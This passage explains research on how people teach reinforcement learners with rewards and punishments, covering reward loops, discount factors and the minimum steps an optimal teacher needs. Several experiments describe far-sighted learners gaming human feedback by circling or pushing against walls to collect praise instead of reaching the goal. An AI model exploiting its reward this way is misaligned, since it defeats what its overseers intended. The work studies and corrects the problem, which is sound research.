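The rat task has no loops, because the dog's move does not affect where the next rat appears. In the garden, though, the most common strategy, which Fido's owner uses in the opening example, would create the loops that give the dog the most reward. A punishment-focused teacher would have no trouble with a reward-maximizing dog, since the dog can avoid every punishment only by following the path home. But people focused on punishment in only six of the 227 sessions.

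A learner has to know the teacher's habits to interpret her silence. Suppose a teacher responds to 90 percent of correct moves and 10 percent of wrong ones. Fido makes a move that has an even chance of being right, and she does nothing. The probability that it was right falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1

If a teacher responds to 10 percent of correct moves and 90 percent of wrong ones, the same silence raises the probability that the move was correct from 0.5 to 0.9. If she responds equally often to both, the probability stays at 0.5.

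Teachers also sometimes change strategy during a lesson. Loftin and colleagues found that teachers in the first study ended with the strategy they had started with in 84.7 percent of sessions. Ten of the 64 sessions that began reward-focused ended balanced, so the dog could no longer learn much from silence, which had earlier meant "wrong".

These habits seem to depend more on the teacher than on the learner's appearance. In the first study, people with some experience of training dogs tended to be reward-focused, while those with none tended to be balanced. A later study recruited 211 workers on Mechanical Turk and showed them a dog, a robot, a snake or a plain arrow. The workers used the balanced strategy in 83 to 88 percent of sessions with each learner. They could earn a bonus for successful training, which may have encouraged them to give more feedback. The garden teachers were also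 recruited on Mechanical Turk, and most responded explicitly to both right and wrong moves.

### Telling the explanations apart

Loops alone cannot settle why people reward as they do, because teachers with quite different aims would create them:

| Why the teacher rewards | When this creates a loop | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| To say that a move was correct | When a wrong move leads back to rewarded ones and costs less than they earn | She changes her rewards when she learns that the dog only wants biscuits |
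| As an incentive, without foreseeing the loop | In the same situations | She expects the dog to go home and changes her rewards only after seeing why it circles |
| To encourage the learner | When praise for trying outweighs punishment for mistakes | She gives more reward to a dog that is struggling |
| To point to the next move | When the learner credits the hint to the move it has just made | She creates fewer loops when she has a separate way to give hints |

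Whichever of these aims a teacher has, reward loops also depend on what she means by silence. If she gives no feedback for wrong moves, loops yield the learner more reward, and if she gives none for correct moves, the loops disappear.

The main dispute is whether people reward this way because they use rewards as messages or because they don't foresee the loop. Researchers could test this by telling half of the teachers that the dog wants as many biscuits as possible and the other half that it wants to learn which moves are correct. If teachers use rewards as messages, those told that the dog wants biscuits should stop rewarding the early steps before they ever see a loop. If teachers don't foresee the loop, this information should make little difference, but seeing a dog circle for biscuits should change how they reward.

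A teacher might also intend her rewards as messages and be unable to design good incentives even once she knows she needs them. The experimenter could test for this by showing her a complete set of rewards for the garden and asking where a dog that only wants biscuits would go from the fourth tile.

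## How far ahead the learner looks: the discounting experiments

A positive reward cycle misleads a learner only if the learner looks far enough ahead to profit from it, whatever the teacher means by her rewards. The designer sets how far ahead the learner looks by choosing the discount factor. The computer scientists W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone came across the problem some years before Ho and colleagues, while building programs that ordinary people could train. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) showed that far-sighted learners, those with a discount factor close to 1, fail in tasks that end at a goal. A year later, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, they tried to make far-sighted learning work.

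Knox and Stone began with a pattern in earlier systems that nobody had remarked on. When a programmer writes the reward rule, the discount factor is rarely below 0.9, but designers whose programs learned from people had mostly chosen lower values. The chat-room program Cobot used 0.7, the kitchen robot Sophie used 0.75, three others used 0.75 or 0.9, and Knox and Stone's own earlier system, TAMER, used 0. A controller for an artificial limb used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent, of its value. The two researchers had to email some of the designers to find out what values they had used. Knox and Stone suspected that low discount factors worked better because people give more reward than punishment.

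### Learning to predict the teacher

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) base TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on the idea that an attentive teacher has already considered where a move leads by the time she judges it. The program can therefore treat each piece of feedback as a label on the last move or two, whereas a program that gets one reward at the end of a long game has to work out which of its many moves deserved it.

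Because people take time to react, TAMER first has to match the feedback to the moves it was for. In the maze experiments described below, each move lasts about 0.8 seconds, and feedback is applied to the window between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds before it was given. Suppose the teacher presses the reward key 0.2 seconds after a new move begins. Four fifths of the window falls within the previous move, so that move gets 0.8 of the reward and the new move gets 0.2.

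Next, TAMER fits a model that predicts the teacher's feedback for each action in each state. Each new label shifts the prediction slightly toward the teacher's feedback and, in the maze, also slightly shifts the predictions for neighboring squares. The 2009 version made no change when the teacher gave no feedback, since she might have stopped watching. The maze version updates after every move, so silence gradually pulls its predictions toward 0.

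TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It usually doesn't need random moves to explore, because if the teacher keeps punishing an action, the predicted feedback for that action falls until another ranks higher, and TAMER tries that one instead.

For their later experiments, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which learns the same model of the teacher as TAMER but uses it to plan. "VI" stands for value iteration, a standard planning method that calculates the value of every state from a complete map, as the model-based dog does in the garden. VI-TAMER goes through the whole maze about 40 times per move, so its plan reflects new feedback within a few moves at most. If γ is 0, it acts exactly like TAMER. With a higher γ, it closely resembles the planners that Ho and colleagues later gave their teachers.

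This design let Knox and Stone change only the discount factor. Because VI-TAMER comes close to the best policy for the feedback it predicts, they could attribute failed training to the learning objective rather than to a program that was slow to maximize it.

### Praise for players that lose

To measure how much people favor reward, Knox and Stone added up the feedback that each of 46 teachers had given while training TAMER programs. Of these teachers, 27 had taught the computer game Tetris and 19 had taught mountain car, a standard test in which a simulated car has to drive back and forth between two hills to get to the top of one. Forty-five teachers had given more reward than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts.

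Eight of the Tetris programs could not clear ten lines a game, but their teachers gave them more reward than punishment, so good performance doesn't explain this tendency. Sophie's teachers had it too. But all these learners were myopic or fairly close to it, so we can't tell from the figures how people treat a far-sighted one.

Knox and Stone then used the 19 fitted models from mountain car in place of human teachers. A new program learned from each model at 15 discount factors between 0 and 1. It made 4,000 attempts at each setting, and each attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

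With a discount factor of 1, the program ended up with the worst possible score under all 19 models, and with 0.99 it did so under 18 of them. Yet under every model, it collected more predicted feedback per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched the cars trained on five of the models at a discount factor of 1, and all five kept driving through roughly the same circuit.

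These programs often drove well for a while before their performance quickly fell to the minimum, much as a dog might walk home correctly until he discovers the loop. An important weakness of the experiment is that the original teachers had trained myopic learners and may have adapted their feedback to them. People might do better if they could see a far-sighted learner respond.

### Forty-two teachers and a thirsty robot

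In the next experiment, workers on Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot frog called Kermitbot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves. One key gave a reward of 1 and another a punishment of −1, and teachers could press a key several times for stronger feedback. Their instructions were to teach the robot to reach the water as fast as possible, using any method they chose. Teachers whose robots finished in the top half would earn 25 percent more.

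Each teacher first steered the robot to the water three times and gave a practice lesson. For each teacher's real lesson, Knox and Stone randomly set the robot's discount factor to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. An episode ended when the robot reached the water, and the lesson ended after five episodes or 300 moves. They recruited 50 teachers and analyzed the results of 42, excluding those who had incomplete records or gave almost no feedback.

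The significance tests they report imply the following results for four of the groups:

| Discount factor | Teachers | Learners that reached the water all five times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |

The seven learners with a discount factor of 0.99 had a success rate between those of the learners at 0.9 and at 1. The groups are small, but chance would not easily explain how much more often the myopic learners succeeded than those at 0.9 and at 1. Chance could explain the difference in success rate between the learners at 0 and at 0.7.

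Because the maze has separate squares, Knox and Stone could search every fitted model for loops whose feedback added up to more than zero. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83 percent. (The 2013 paper gives 66.7 percent, but in the other two papers that figure is the share of teachers who gave more reward than punishment.) A loop could be as short as one move, since a robot that walks into a wall stays where it is. If the model predicts positive feedback for that move, a far-sighted robot can collect reward by pushing against the wall forever.

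All ten teachers of fully myopic learners left at least one profitable loop, yet all ten robots reached the water every time. The robots succeeded because they compared only the feedback for the next move, not because their teachers were better at avoiding loops.

The teachers' balance of reward and punishment changed with the discount factor. At 0, all of them gave more reward than punishment. At 0.7, five of eight did, and at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. Within each group, every robot that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any robot that did. This would be strange without the reward loops.

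Knox and Stone think that people who gave too much reward failed with far-sighted learners, and that some of the others adapted. One teacher of a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 wrote that the reward key produced little response and that only the punishment key worked. Ho and colleagues found less adaptation in their published experiments. But a teacher who judges every move as before will also give more punishment to a learner that makes more wrong moves, so a shift toward punishment need not mean that teachers changed strategy.

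Half of the teachers who gave mostly punishment still left a profitable loop. The seven teachers who left none all gave less than 0.63 units of reward for each unit of punishment.

A designer could prevent reward loops by making all feedback negative, with praise as the mildest punishment. Every step would then lower the learner's total, so a far-sighted learner would end the episode as soon as it could. Knox and Stone reject this because it works only if every way of ending the episode is a success. For example, a driving program that loses points for every second on the road could lose fewer points by crashing.

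### Sending the learner back to the start

A far-sighted robot avoids the water because reaching it ends the praise. To remedy this, Knox and Stone made the task continue after the robot reached the water. The program treated that move as leading directly to the starting square and counted feedback from the next round toward the return. The teacher still saw the same maze and used the same feedback keys.

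The garden example shows why this helps. Suppose Fido goes back to the start of the path each time he enters the house, and his teacher gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. Walking home now earns +1 on every move forever, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. The four-move loop through the flowerbeds is still worth only 5.76 from the start. Since +1 is the highest reward for any move, the loop is worth less than walking home at any discount factor below 1.

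The remedy also works for an owner who gives a biscuit for each step forward and nothing for a step back. Pacing gets Fido a biscuit on every second move, while repeatedly walking home gets him one on every move. It doesn't help the state trainers, who reward any step onto the path. They give Fido +1 per move for pacing too, so he has no reason to prefer the house.

Knox and Stone give a more general reason to expect an improvement. If a teacher adds the same bonus, c, to her feedback for every move in a task that never ends, she raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that ends, the bonus favors policies that take longer, and a large enough bonus makes it better never to finish.

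For the continuing version, Knox and Stone recruited 25 teachers for each of the same five discount factors and analyzed 107 lessons. At a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within 300 moves, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. Success rates did not differ detectably among the discount factors below 1. Knox and Stone had expected a weaker result at 1, a value that designers generally avoid in continuing tasks.

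More praise no longer went with failure, and at discount factors of 0.9 and below, the more successful robots had received relatively more reward, as one would expect if teachers praise good performance. Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first case of a far-sighted program learning successfully from a live teacher's feedback. The limb controller had the same discount factor, but its time steps were so short that it looked only a moment ahead, whereas Kermitbot's moves took 0.8 seconds, so a reward eight seconds away kept 90 percent of its value.

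Comparing this experiment with the earlier one is a little risky, since different people took part at different times and only seven had taught the episodic robot at 0.99. A later experiment was a fairer test because it randomly assigned teachers to the two versions. It also added a black pit, closer to the start than the water, that sent the robot back to the start. In the episodic version, falling into the pit ended the episode, so a teacher could no longer succeed by punishing everything.

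Both versions used VI-TAMER with a discount factor of 0.99. The 15 teachers with the continuing version were far more likely than the 16 with the episodic version to get the robot to the water at least ten times in 450 moves (p < 0.0001). Robots in the continuing version also completed more rounds and first reached the water sooner.

### What a far-sighted learner can work out

Even if a myopic learner does as well in the maze as a far-sighted one, a designer has a reason to choose the far-sighted learner, though its program is less simple. In a square where the teacher has never judged its moves, a far-sighted learner can use the map to find which move leads toward feedback it already expects, while a myopic learner has almost nothing to guide it.

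Knox and Stone tested this after the continuing lessons, using only the robots that had reached the water five times in 300 moves. They first placed each robot in turn on the ten squares off the shortest route and gave it 100 moves each time to reach the water. Robots with higher discount factors succeeded more often. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 robots found the water from all ten squares.

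A robot could pass this test without learning that the water was the goal. If its teacher had rewarded every step along the route, the robot only had to plan its way back to the route and follow it. Robots with different discount factors may also have visited those squares different numbers of times during the lesson, which could explain part of the difference.

In a second, harder test, Knox and Stone blocked a square on the shortest route, two squares below the water, so the robot had to find another way. They also set the predicted feedback to 0 for the two moves that used to enter that square, since the teacher had never judged those moves with the obstacle in place. Nine of 19 robots reached the water within 100 moves at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9, 1 of 12 at 1, and none at values below 0.9.

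So some far-sighted robots had learned enough to replace a route their teachers had taught them, while the myopic ones had learned only the route. But even with a discount factor of 0.99, more than half of the robots failed. Several teachers described rewarding correct moves and punishing wrong ones, which gives a learner no separate information about the goal. A far-sighted learner can plan for a goal only as well as the feedback identifies it.

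### When praise keeps the learner near home

VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of every square because the maze has only 30. In a larger task, a program has to concentrate on some states, and many standard methods, including Q-learning, mainly update those near the learner. To test how this affects teaching, Knox and Stone built an asynchronous version, aVI-TAMER. It simulates sequences of 40 moves from the robot's current square and updates only the actions along them.

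Each of the three groups started with 26 teachers, and all the learners used a discount factor of 0.99. After exclusions, 22 taught the original planner in the continuing maze, 19 taught the local planner in the same maze, and 18 taught the local planner in the episodic maze. In the continuing maze, the original planner needed 93 moves on average to reach the water for the first time, and the local planner needed 272. The local planner was also much less likely to reach the water ten times within 450 moves (p = 0.0001). Its results in the continuing and episodic mazes did not differ detectably.

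Knox and Stone suspect that the teachers' praise is again part of the cause. The program starts with a value of 0 for every action. After the teacher gives some rewards, nearby squares gain positive values, while distant ones the program has not updated stay at 0. Suppose the robot can return to a familiar corridor worth 2 or enter an unexplored one worth 0. It returns to the familiar corridor, even if the water is at the end of the other one.

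Each time the robot returns, it updates the values of the same area again, which may raise them further and draw it back. It also stays away from the squares near the water, so the teacher can't make them more attractive by praising it there. When Knox and Stone ran both planners on the same records of four lessons, the local planner left the values of many distant squares at 0.

The original planner updated its estimates about 4,800 times per move, while the local planner in the continuing maze updated its estimates a median of 589 times. Knox and Stone doubt that this difference explains the gap, because the number of possible sequences grows so fast that four times as many updates would extend the local planner's full search by less than one move.

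The continuing task may still have helped the local planner keep what it had learned. Of the robots that took the shortest route at least once in their first five rounds, 4 of 11 later went back to worse routes in the continuing maze, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic one. With so few robots, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Mountain car gives clearer evidence that continuing helps even with local updates. Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with the 19 fitted models, but sent the car back to the start whenever it reached the top. The continuing version did better at every discount factor from 0.3 up, and at 0.99 it took about 153 fewer steps per attempt. But its average performance still peaked at 0.7, fell steadily above that, and was especially poor above 0.9. The lead at 0.7 over a fully myopic car could be due to chance.

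An obvious remedy for the local planner is to give it optimistic starting values. In 2013, Knox and Stone rejected this for complex tasks because the robot would try nearly everything, ignore much of the teacher's feedback in the meantime and tire her. The optimistic Q-learners in Ho's experiments later gave teachers this kind of trouble. In their longer article, though, Knox and Stone suggest that mild optimism, or a realistic estimate of the average reward, might be enough.

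The experiment with the pit produced one result in favor of the local planner, aVI-TAMER. In the episodic version, where VI-TAMER did badly, aVI-TAMER was more likely to reach the water ten times (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone's explanation is that a worse planner is less likely to find the loops with net positive reward. Ho and colleagues later also found that people had less success with learners that were better at maximizing reward.

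Knox and Stone recommended myopic learners for practical systems, because any sizable task would probably force the program to rely on local updates. They recommended far-sighted learners in continuing tasks only for research into ways of planning that praise does not confine to familiar places.

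## How far people fall short of the best possible teacher

A myopic learner never exploits a reward loop, but it can still be hard to teach, because it has to reach a place before anyone can teach it what to do there. Suppose a father wants to teach his six-year-old daughter to forage for wild berries. He takes her to a bush and praises her for picking from it. She likes the berries and the praise, so she stays there and never learns to look for another bush. To teach her to forage, he has to get her to leave a bush where she is doing well.

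Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, built a dog-training lesson with the same difficulty and estimated how quickly a perfect teacher could give it. The garden experiments had shown that people teach some learners better than others, but not how well a perfect teacher could have taught them.

### A dog that starts beside its door

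The dog moves left or right along a row of four tiles, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with the door of its house at the right end. It starts on tile 4. If it goes left from tile 1, it stays where it is. If it goes right from tile 4, it passes through the door and reappears on tile 4. The teacher has 40 steps to make it prefer going right on all four tiles.

All the entries in the dog's table start at 0, so it picks a direction at random on any tile where it has had no feedback. On other tiles, it usually takes the direction with the higher entry. With ε at 0.1, it picks at random on 10 percent of steps, and half of those picks match the higher entry, so it goes the other way on 5 percent of steps.

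The obvious way to teach the dog to go home is to reward it for going home. After one reward on tile 4, it goes through the door 95 percent of the time and reappears where it can go through again. It goes left only about twice in 40 steps, and may turn back before it gets past tile 3, so the teacher has almost no chance to teach it about the other tiles.

If a teacher gives a myopic dog +1 for every step right and −1 for every step left, the dog learns what to do on a tile from a single move there, because a reward raises the entry for right above 0 and a punishment lowers the entry for left below 0. So the lesson ends after the dog's first move on tile 1. One dog in eight reaches tile 1 directly, by happening to go left on its first visit to tiles 4, 3 and 2.

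A dog that turns back has a harder time because it has already learned to go right on every tile it has visited. If it turned back on tile 2 and returned to the door, it needs three random steps left in a row to reach tile 1, which has a 1 in 8,000 chance. About a quarter of dogs would learn all four tiles within 40 steps. Without a time limit, the average lesson would last more than 4,200 steps.

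A better teacher first drives the dog away from its house by punishing it for going through the door or rewarding it for going left, until it reaches tile 1. Then she teaches it to go right on each tile, which means undoing what she taught it on the way out. Her early feedback should be as mild as possible, because strong feedback takes longer to undo.

### Teaching as a control problem

To find the best strategy, Chuang and colleagues treated teaching as a decision problem of its own. The teacher's state consists of the tile the dog started from, the move it just made, the tile where it landed and its whole table of values. Her action is the reward she gives. She is penalized 1 point for each step until the dog's table gives moving right a higher value than moving left on all four tiles, so the best strategy finishes in the fewest steps.

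The dog's moves are partly random, and even the best strategy takes longer on some occasions than on others. The *teaching dimension* is therefore an average:

teaching dimension = the smallest expected number of steps, over all teaching strategies, until the learner has the target policy

A teaching strategy here can give different feedback for the same move at different times. The optimal teacher may punish the dog for going through the door at the start of the lesson and reward it for the same move at the end. She can do this because she knows every entry in the dog's table and exactly how a reward will change it.

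Chuang and colleagues approximated the best teaching strategy by training one reinforcement learner to teach another. They used TD3, an algorithm that handles actions on a continuous scale, such as the size of a reward. The teaching algorithm practiced for 5,000 simulated lessons of up to 200 steps each. In 1,000 further runs, the best strategy it had found needed 11.0 steps on average.

### Why an optimal teacher finds all Q-learners equally easy

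The dog in this calculation had a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The dogs that people taught had different settings, but Chuang and colleagues could use the figure of 11 steps for all of them. A theorem guarantees that an optimal teacher needs the same expected number of steps to bring any two Q-learners to a given target policy if they learn in the same environment, explore equally often and start out ranking the actions in each state in the same order.

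The proof rests on two facts about Q-learning. What the learner does depends only on how its table ranks the actions in each state, and each experience changes only one entry. A teacher who knows the learning rule can move that entry to any value x by giving the reward

r = [x − (1 − α)Q(s, a)]/α − γ max Q(s′, a′)

So whatever effect a reward has on the ranking in one learner's table, the other learner's teacher can choose a reward that has the same effect on the ranking in the other table. If both learners also make the same random choices, they take the same steps and reach the target policy at the same time, so their teaching dimensions are equal.

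The size of the reward needed can vary greatly with the dog's learning rate. Suppose the entry for right is 0.5, the entry for left is 0, and the teacher wants to lower the entry for right to −0.1 so that the dog goes left next time. Assume that the tile where the dog lands has no value yet. A punishment of −0.17 is enough if the dog's learning rate is 0.9, but the punishment has to be −5.5 if the learning rate is 0.1.

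People in the experiment gave rewards and punishments with a slider that ran from −1 to 1. With the full punishment of −1 each time, the slow dog's entry for right falls to 0.35, 0.22, 0.09 and then −0.02, so the teacher has to punish the dog four times. The two dogs are equally easy to teach only if the teacher can reward and punish without limit.

Chuang and colleagues reasoned that if all the learners are equally teachable, people will do best with the one that most resembles the learner they have in mind. But with a limited slider, some learners may be harder for anyone to teach, so people's results may not show which kind of learner they have in mind.

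### Six kinds of dog

Of 791 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 749 remained after exclusions: 11 did not finish, 19 ran into an error, and 12 chose "do nothing" on almost every step. Each person trained three dogs of the same kind.

Four kinds were Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.9 and discount factors of 0, 0.1, 0.45 and 0.9. The other two were simplified action-signaling learners, AS1 and AS2. AS1 keeps a probability for each action on each tile. After feedback r, it multiplies the probability of the action it took by e^(κr), where κ is a fixed positive number, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When κ is 2, this is the same rule the uniform-prior learner in the garden uses.

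Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of feedback adds κr to the logarithm. Rescaling doesn't change which action ranks highest, and κ affects all actions alike, so the dog's behavior depends only on the sum of the feedback for each move. AS2 uses the average instead. It is a myopic Q-learner whose learning rate for a move is 1/n the nth time it makes the move, so it adjusts less to each new experience.

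A "brain scanner" on the screen showed everyone the dog's current preferences as arrows and turned a tile green once the dog planned to go the correct way from it. Whenever the program was about to make a random move, a squirrel appeared in that direction and the dog chased it, so teachers could tell random moves from intended ones. Half of the groups could also preview the effect of their feedback, because the arrows changed while they dragged the slider. The others saw the effect only after giving feedback. Before starting, everyone had to answer every question in a long quiz correctly and was told to use as few steps as possible.

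| Learner | Preview | Teachers | Dogs taught, percent (95 percent interval) | Steps when successful (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | Yes | 57 | 51.3 (43.4–59.2) | 20.9 (19.5–22.3) |
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | No | 57 | 47.4 (39.4–55.3) | 22.3 (20.8–23.8) |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | Yes | 57 | 47.1 (39.3–54.9) | 21.3 (19.7–22.9) |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | No | 55 | 46.5 (38.4–54.7) | 22.5 (20.6–24.4) |
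| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | Yes | 57 | 36.9 (29.4–44.5) | 21.5 (19.5–23.5) |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | No | 61 | 35.2 (27.8–42.5) | 23.8 (21.8–25.8) |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | Yes | 68 | 21.9 (16.0–27.9) | 22.0 (19.9–24.2) |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | No | 65 | 24.6 (18.4–30.8) | 25.2 (22.9–27.4) |
| AS1 (adds up feedback) | Yes | 66 | 30.1 (23.4–36.7) | 20.6 (18.8–22.2) |
| AS1 (adds up feedback) | No | 71 | 33.3 (26.7–40.0) | 24.3 (22.6–25.9) |
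| AS2 (averages feedback) | Yes | 68 | 26.7 (20.2–33.1) | 21.8 (19.6–23.9) |
| AS2 (averages feedback) | No | 67 | 26.3 (20.1–32.6) | 21.2 (19.2–23.2) |

People's success rate fell from about half with a discount factor of 0 to less than a quarter at 0.9, which agrees with Knox and Stone's earlier evidence that people teach short-sighted learners more easily. Even when people succeeded, they needed about twice as many steps as the computed teacher. Chuang and colleagues call people "quite successful", although participants failed with about two thirds of the dogs overall.

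The preview saved one to four steps with every learner except AS2, but it had no detectable effect on how many dogs people taught (p = 0.42). One likely reason is that everyone could already see the dog's preferences. A preview helps a teacher choose how far to drag the slider, but it doesn't help her realize that she should send the dog away from its door.

### Undoing an earlier lesson

Action-signaling learners were the easiest to teach in the garden, but in this task people successfully taught only 26 to 33 percent of the action-signaling dogs, compared with about half of the myopic Q-learners. None of these dogs takes future rewards into account, so the discount factor can't explain the difference.

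The likely explanation, which Chuang and colleagues don't test, is that the lesson requires the dog to unlearn things. Suppose the teacher lures the dog away from its house by giving it +1 for going left from tile 4 on three occasions. When she later wants it to go right there, she gives −1 for going left. The table shows what the dog then thinks of going left, if it has had no feedback for going right and so values that at 0:

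| Learner | After three rewards | After one punishment | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0, α = 0.9 | 0.999 | −0.80 | −0.98 | −0.998 | −1.00 |
| AS1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AS2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.14 |

One punishment reverses the Q-learner's preference, because a learning rate of 0.9 overwrites nearly all of its earlier experience. Both action-signaling learners need four punishments before they clearly prefer right. The dog has to step left again to receive each one, then return to tile 4 before the teacher can give the next, so the correction takes up much of the 40 steps. In the garden, a teacher never had to encourage a move that she would later want to discourage, and remembering earlier feedback for a long time did no harm.

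Chuang and colleagues conclude that people teach best when the discount factor is small and the learning rate is large, but all four of their Q-learners had the same learning rate. Comparing AS2 with the myopic Q-learner (γ = 0) helps fill this gap, because they differ only in that AS2's learning rate shrinks with experience. People taught about half as many AS2 dogs, so a large learning rate seems to help, at least in a task that involves unlearning.

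Reward loops can't account for most of the shortfall. A dog with a discount factor of 0 ignores future rewards, so a loop can't attract it, yet people still failed to teach half of these dogs. Pacing between tiles also earns no net reward when a teacher rewards steps right and punishes steps left equally. But a teacher who rewards steps in both directions, first to lure the dog away and then to bring it back, could make pacing worthwhile for a dog with a high discount factor.

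Far-sighted dogs also react to feedback in ways that are hard to predict. Take the dog with a discount factor of 0.9, and suppose it has had one full reward for going right from tile 4 and then one for going right from tile 3. The first makes its entry worth 0.9. The second is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or 1.63, because the dog counts on being rewarded again on tile 4. If the entry for going left from tile 4 is 0 and the teacher gives that step a full punishment, the entry becomes

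0.9 × (−1 + 0.9 × 1.63) = 0.42

The dog now likes a step that the teacher has just punished as hard as she can. A myopic learner never surprises people this way, and Chuang and colleagues suggest that people prefer such a learner because they can predict what their feedback will do to it.

### Is eleven steps the right yardstick?

The figure of 11 steps comes from a search by a learning algorithm, which may miss the best strategy. A simple strategy seems to take fewer steps. After every move on tiles 2, 3 and 4, the teacher punishes the dog just enough to make it prefer the other direction on that tile. If it went left, it learns to go right there, as she ultimately wants, and if it went right, it will go left on its next visit. On tile 1, she rewards a step right or punishes a step left, which ends the lesson.

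Suppose for the moment that the dog makes no random moves once it has a preference. If it goes left on its first visit to each tile, the lesson takes four steps. Going right on its first visit to tile 4 adds one step. Going right on its first visit to tile 3 adds three, and on tile 2 it adds five, because the dog returns to the door before it turns left again. Each of these detours has a chance of one half, so the average is

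4 + 0.5 × (1 + 3 + 5) = 8.5

With random moves on a tenth of all steps, the average rises to 8.7, or to 10.3 if the return from the door counts as a separate step, which is still below 11. A teacher with a slider from −1 to 1 could use this strategy on a myopic dog if she began with mild punishments and made each one slightly harsher than the last. So the gap between people and the best possible teacher is probably wider than Chuang and colleagues report.

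However, they removed every dog that someone had trained in fewer steps than the optimal average, which makes the gap look wider than it is. This excluded 203 of 2,247 dogs, or 9 percent. In their example, a teacher punishes every step, but the dog happens to go left each time and learns the policy in four steps. They think such a success more likely shows luck and a misunderstanding of the goal than good teaching.

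But the optimal teacher's average of 11 steps also includes lucky lessons. Punishing every step is also close to the strategy just described. Without random moves, that strategy takes 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 or 13 steps, all equally likely, so the exclusion rule would exclude three quarters of that teacher's dogs. The rule also prevents any group of people from averaging fewer than 11 steps. Restoring the 203 excluded dogs raises the overall success rate from about 35 to about 41 percent and shortens the average successful lesson from 22 steps to between 18 and 20.

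Another distortion favors people, because their average includes only the dogs that learned within 40 steps, while the computed teacher's average includes its slow lessons too. A person who trains one dog in 20 steps and fails with the next two still has an average of 20.

A lower benchmark is a teacher who rewards every step to the right and punishes every step to the left. She teaches about a quarter of myopic dogs in time, but most of her successes take ten steps or fewer, so the exclusion rule would reduce her success rate to about 10 percent. People did better than that with every myopic learner, including both action-signaling ones, so many of them must have done more than judge each move.

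Chuang and colleagues also tested this by simulating 1,000 dogs as Q-learners for each participant. The dogs received the participant's own feedback for each move on each tile, but in random order. None ever learned the target policy, so the order of the feedback must have mattered. It is surprising that none succeeded, because shuffling would not affect a teacher who always gave the same feedback for the same move, and some of that teacher's simulated dogs should have succeeded by luck. Either hardly anyone taught that way, or the simulated lessons differed from the real ones in some way besides order.

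Fast teaching is possible here because the feedback can change as the learner changes. Teaching takes more than 4,200 steps on average with fixed judgments, and fewer than nine with punishments that follow the dog's preferences. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) prove a more general result. Under mild conditions, the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states if the feedback adapts to the learner, but exponentially if it doesn't.

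### What the teacher can't control

If the teacher could pick the dog up and put it down on any tile, she would need exactly four steps. She would let it make one move on each tile and reward or punish that move. The other steps in an optimal lesson get the dog to the right tile.

In *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020) worked out how the number of steps needed for teaching grows as the teacher loses control over the learner's surroundings. Their "teaching dimension" is the expected number of steps an optimal teacher needs for the hardest combination of environment, starting table and target policy. In their formulas, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. D is the number of moves needed to reach the hardest-to-reach state, and p is the smallest probability of any transition that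 can occur. Here ε covers only the steps on which the learner goes against its preference, so it would be 0.05 for Chuang's dog.

| What the teacher controls | Steps needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The reward, the learner's action and its position | S |
| The reward and the learner's position | S(A − 1) |
| The reward, and which of the possible next states follows an action | on the order of SAH × [1/(1 − ε)]^D |
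| Only the reward | on the order of SAH × [1/((1 − ε)p)]^D |

A teacher who chooses the learner's actions needs one step per state, because she can have the learner perform the right action and reward it. If the learner chooses its own actions, it may rank the right one last, and she may have to punish the other A − 1 first. With two actions, that still takes one visit per state.

The exponent D appears when the learner has to travel to the states it is being taught. The worst environment that Zhang and colleagues describe is shaped like a peacock, with a corridor of D states as the neck and a fan of states at the end as the tail. Any wrong step in the corridor sends the learner to a dead end, where it stays until the next episode. The learner gets through the corridor with probability (1 − ε)^D, and it has to do so each time the teacher wants to work on a state in the tail.

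With an ε of 0.1, the factor is only 2.9 for a corridor of 10 states, but 194 for one of 50. If each correct step also has only a 50% chance of working, the factor for 10 states rises to about 2,900.

Random exploration makes a learner harder for an optimal teacher to train, because she can steer the dog to the far tiles herself and its random steps interfere. With a teacher who judges every move, though, random steps are almost the dog's only way to reach those tiles.

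Zhang and colleagues use a method called NavTeach to show that these step counts are nearly the best possible. For each state in turn, NavTeach teaches the learner a route there and then the action to take. It begins with states at the ends of routes and works back toward the start, so that later routes don't run through states where it has already taught the target policy. With a dog on four tiles, it would lead the dog to tile 1, teach it to go right there, and then teach it what to do on tiles 2, 3 and 4.

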